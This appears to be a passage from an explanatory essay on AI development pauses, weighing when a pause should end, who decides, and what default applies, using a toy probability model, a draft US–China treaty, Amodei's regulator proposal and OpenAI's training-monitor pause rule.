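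OpenAI's answer to Amodei's essay faces a related difficulty. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, proposed capping how far AI may surpass people, with a series of levels. A company would have to prove it had reliable protections for each level before moving up to it, and the first test would be whether people can see and understand what the model is doing. To measure capability, OpenAI suggested *perplexity*, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that laboratories calculate this score in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare.

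### When a condition needs a latest date

A combined rule might end a pause when researchers are ready or after a set number of years, whichever comes first. A simple example can show when the second part is useful. Suppose that in each year of a pause, there is a 10% chance that researchers become ready to build superintelligence safely and a 3% chance that the pause collapses. These invented numbers give the chance that things go well after each kind of ending:

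| How the pause ends | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|
| Researchers are ready | 95% |
| A planned end before they are ready | 70% |
| Collapse | 30% |

If the pause continues until researchers are ready or it collapses, the probability that they are ready first is 0.10/0.13, or about 77%. The overall chance of a good outcome is 80%, compared with only 70% for a planned end, so the planner should continue the pause. The choice is the same every year, so the planner should never set a latest date. The risk that a treaty might collapse is therefore not enough to justify a planned end.

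A latest end date makes sense if something gets worse with time. Another year of pause raises the chance of a good outcome by 0.10 × (0.95 − 0.70), or 2.5 percentage points, because researchers may become ready. It also lowers that chance by 0.40 times the annual risk of collapse. These effects cancel out when that risk is 6.25%. Suppose the risk starts at 3% and rises by half a percentage point a year as chips and forbidden algorithms accumulate. It reaches 6% in the seventh year and 6.5% in the eighth, so the best rule is to end the pause when researchers are ready or after seven years, whichever comes first. Forethought's objection to a long pause is therefore also a reason to set a latest end date. If nobody can predict how fast the risk will grow, the planner should monitor it and end the pause when it passes 6.25%.

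Doubt about whether the condition can be met can also justify a latest date, even if the risk of collapse stays at 3%. Suppose there is a 20% chance that researchers can never become ready. Each year without success makes this more likely. Waiting another year is worthwhile only while the planner puts the chance that readiness is possible at 48% or more, and it falls below that after fourteen years without success. The planner would then have to accept a planned end with a 70% chance of going well, because continuing would probably lead only to collapse.

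In both cases, the date depends on how bad it would be to go ahead unprepared. If a planned but premature end went well only 30% of the time, it would be no better than collapse, and setting a latest date would not help. This is close to the view of Scher and colleagues, who regard building superintelligence without a solution to alignment as the main danger. The AI Futures Project thinks a planned end could be much better than a collapse. The choice between the two positions depends largely on the terminal value, which here is the estimate of what happens after an unready ending.

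### Who decides, and what happens by default

A planner has to say what ends the period, who can delay the ending, who verifies that the condition holds, and what happens if the date comes first. The draft treaty addresses delay in detail. It has unlimited duration, and its governing council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, can amend it only by consensus, so either country could keep the halt in force by refusing to agree to its end. Either could also leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up its large clusters of AI chips, and others could still act against it if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues concede that these barriers to leaving may fail. North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty despite sanctions, and the United States left a missile treaty of unlimited duration in 2019.

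The treaty's council must hold a review every three years, but the halt continues unless the members agree to change it. A restriction with a renewable date lapses unless someone extends it. This difference in the default can matter more than the likely outcome of any single review. A six-week delay needs eight renewals to last a full year, so if each renewal has a 90% chance, the delay has a 43% chance of lasting that long. Renewal may also become harder as the costs add up. Anthropic had sold shares to the public less than two weeks before Amodei's announcement, and UA.News describes an extension, not the first six weeks, as the main risk for investors.

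Amodei's proposed law would also use renewable dates, but a regulator would decide on renewal. For an initial waiting period of about 60 to 90 days, companies could not use a much more capable new model to improve later models. The regulator could extend the period considerably, and safety work would get limited exceptions. Amodei also wants government agencies or licensed independent organisations to test models, and outside assessors to work inside the companies with the same access as employees, as bank supervisors do. A regulator could then forbid the release of a model that was too dangerous. By contrast, in OpenAI's proposal for levels, Altman and Brockman did not specify what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

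An outside certifier removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but passing a test doesn't prove that a system is safe. Whoever writes the test also gains influence. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to obtain rules that would protect it from competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts this, because companies usually capture their regulators slowly and out of sight, while the public is watching the debate over AI and mostly distrusts the industry. If rival companies instead agreed among themselves to slow down, the authorities might treat it as a cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be lawful. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), Pachocki told reporters in August that the industry should start building tools to coordinate its pace "across labs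 and across countries".

The easiest point to overlook is what happens when time runs out, but one of OpenAI's safeguards handles it well. When its monitoring system flags something suspicious during training, the company alerts its safety, security and research teams. According to OpenAI, they are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule sets a condition and a deadline, specifies who judges the evidence, and defaults to stopping. A pause with the same cautious default would continue past its planned end until someone had shown that it was safe to lift, so the planned date would be a deadline for producing that evidence. The AI Futures Project would accept the opposite default in 2040, letting a pause end without that evidence, because it expects a pause that goes on too long to end in a race.
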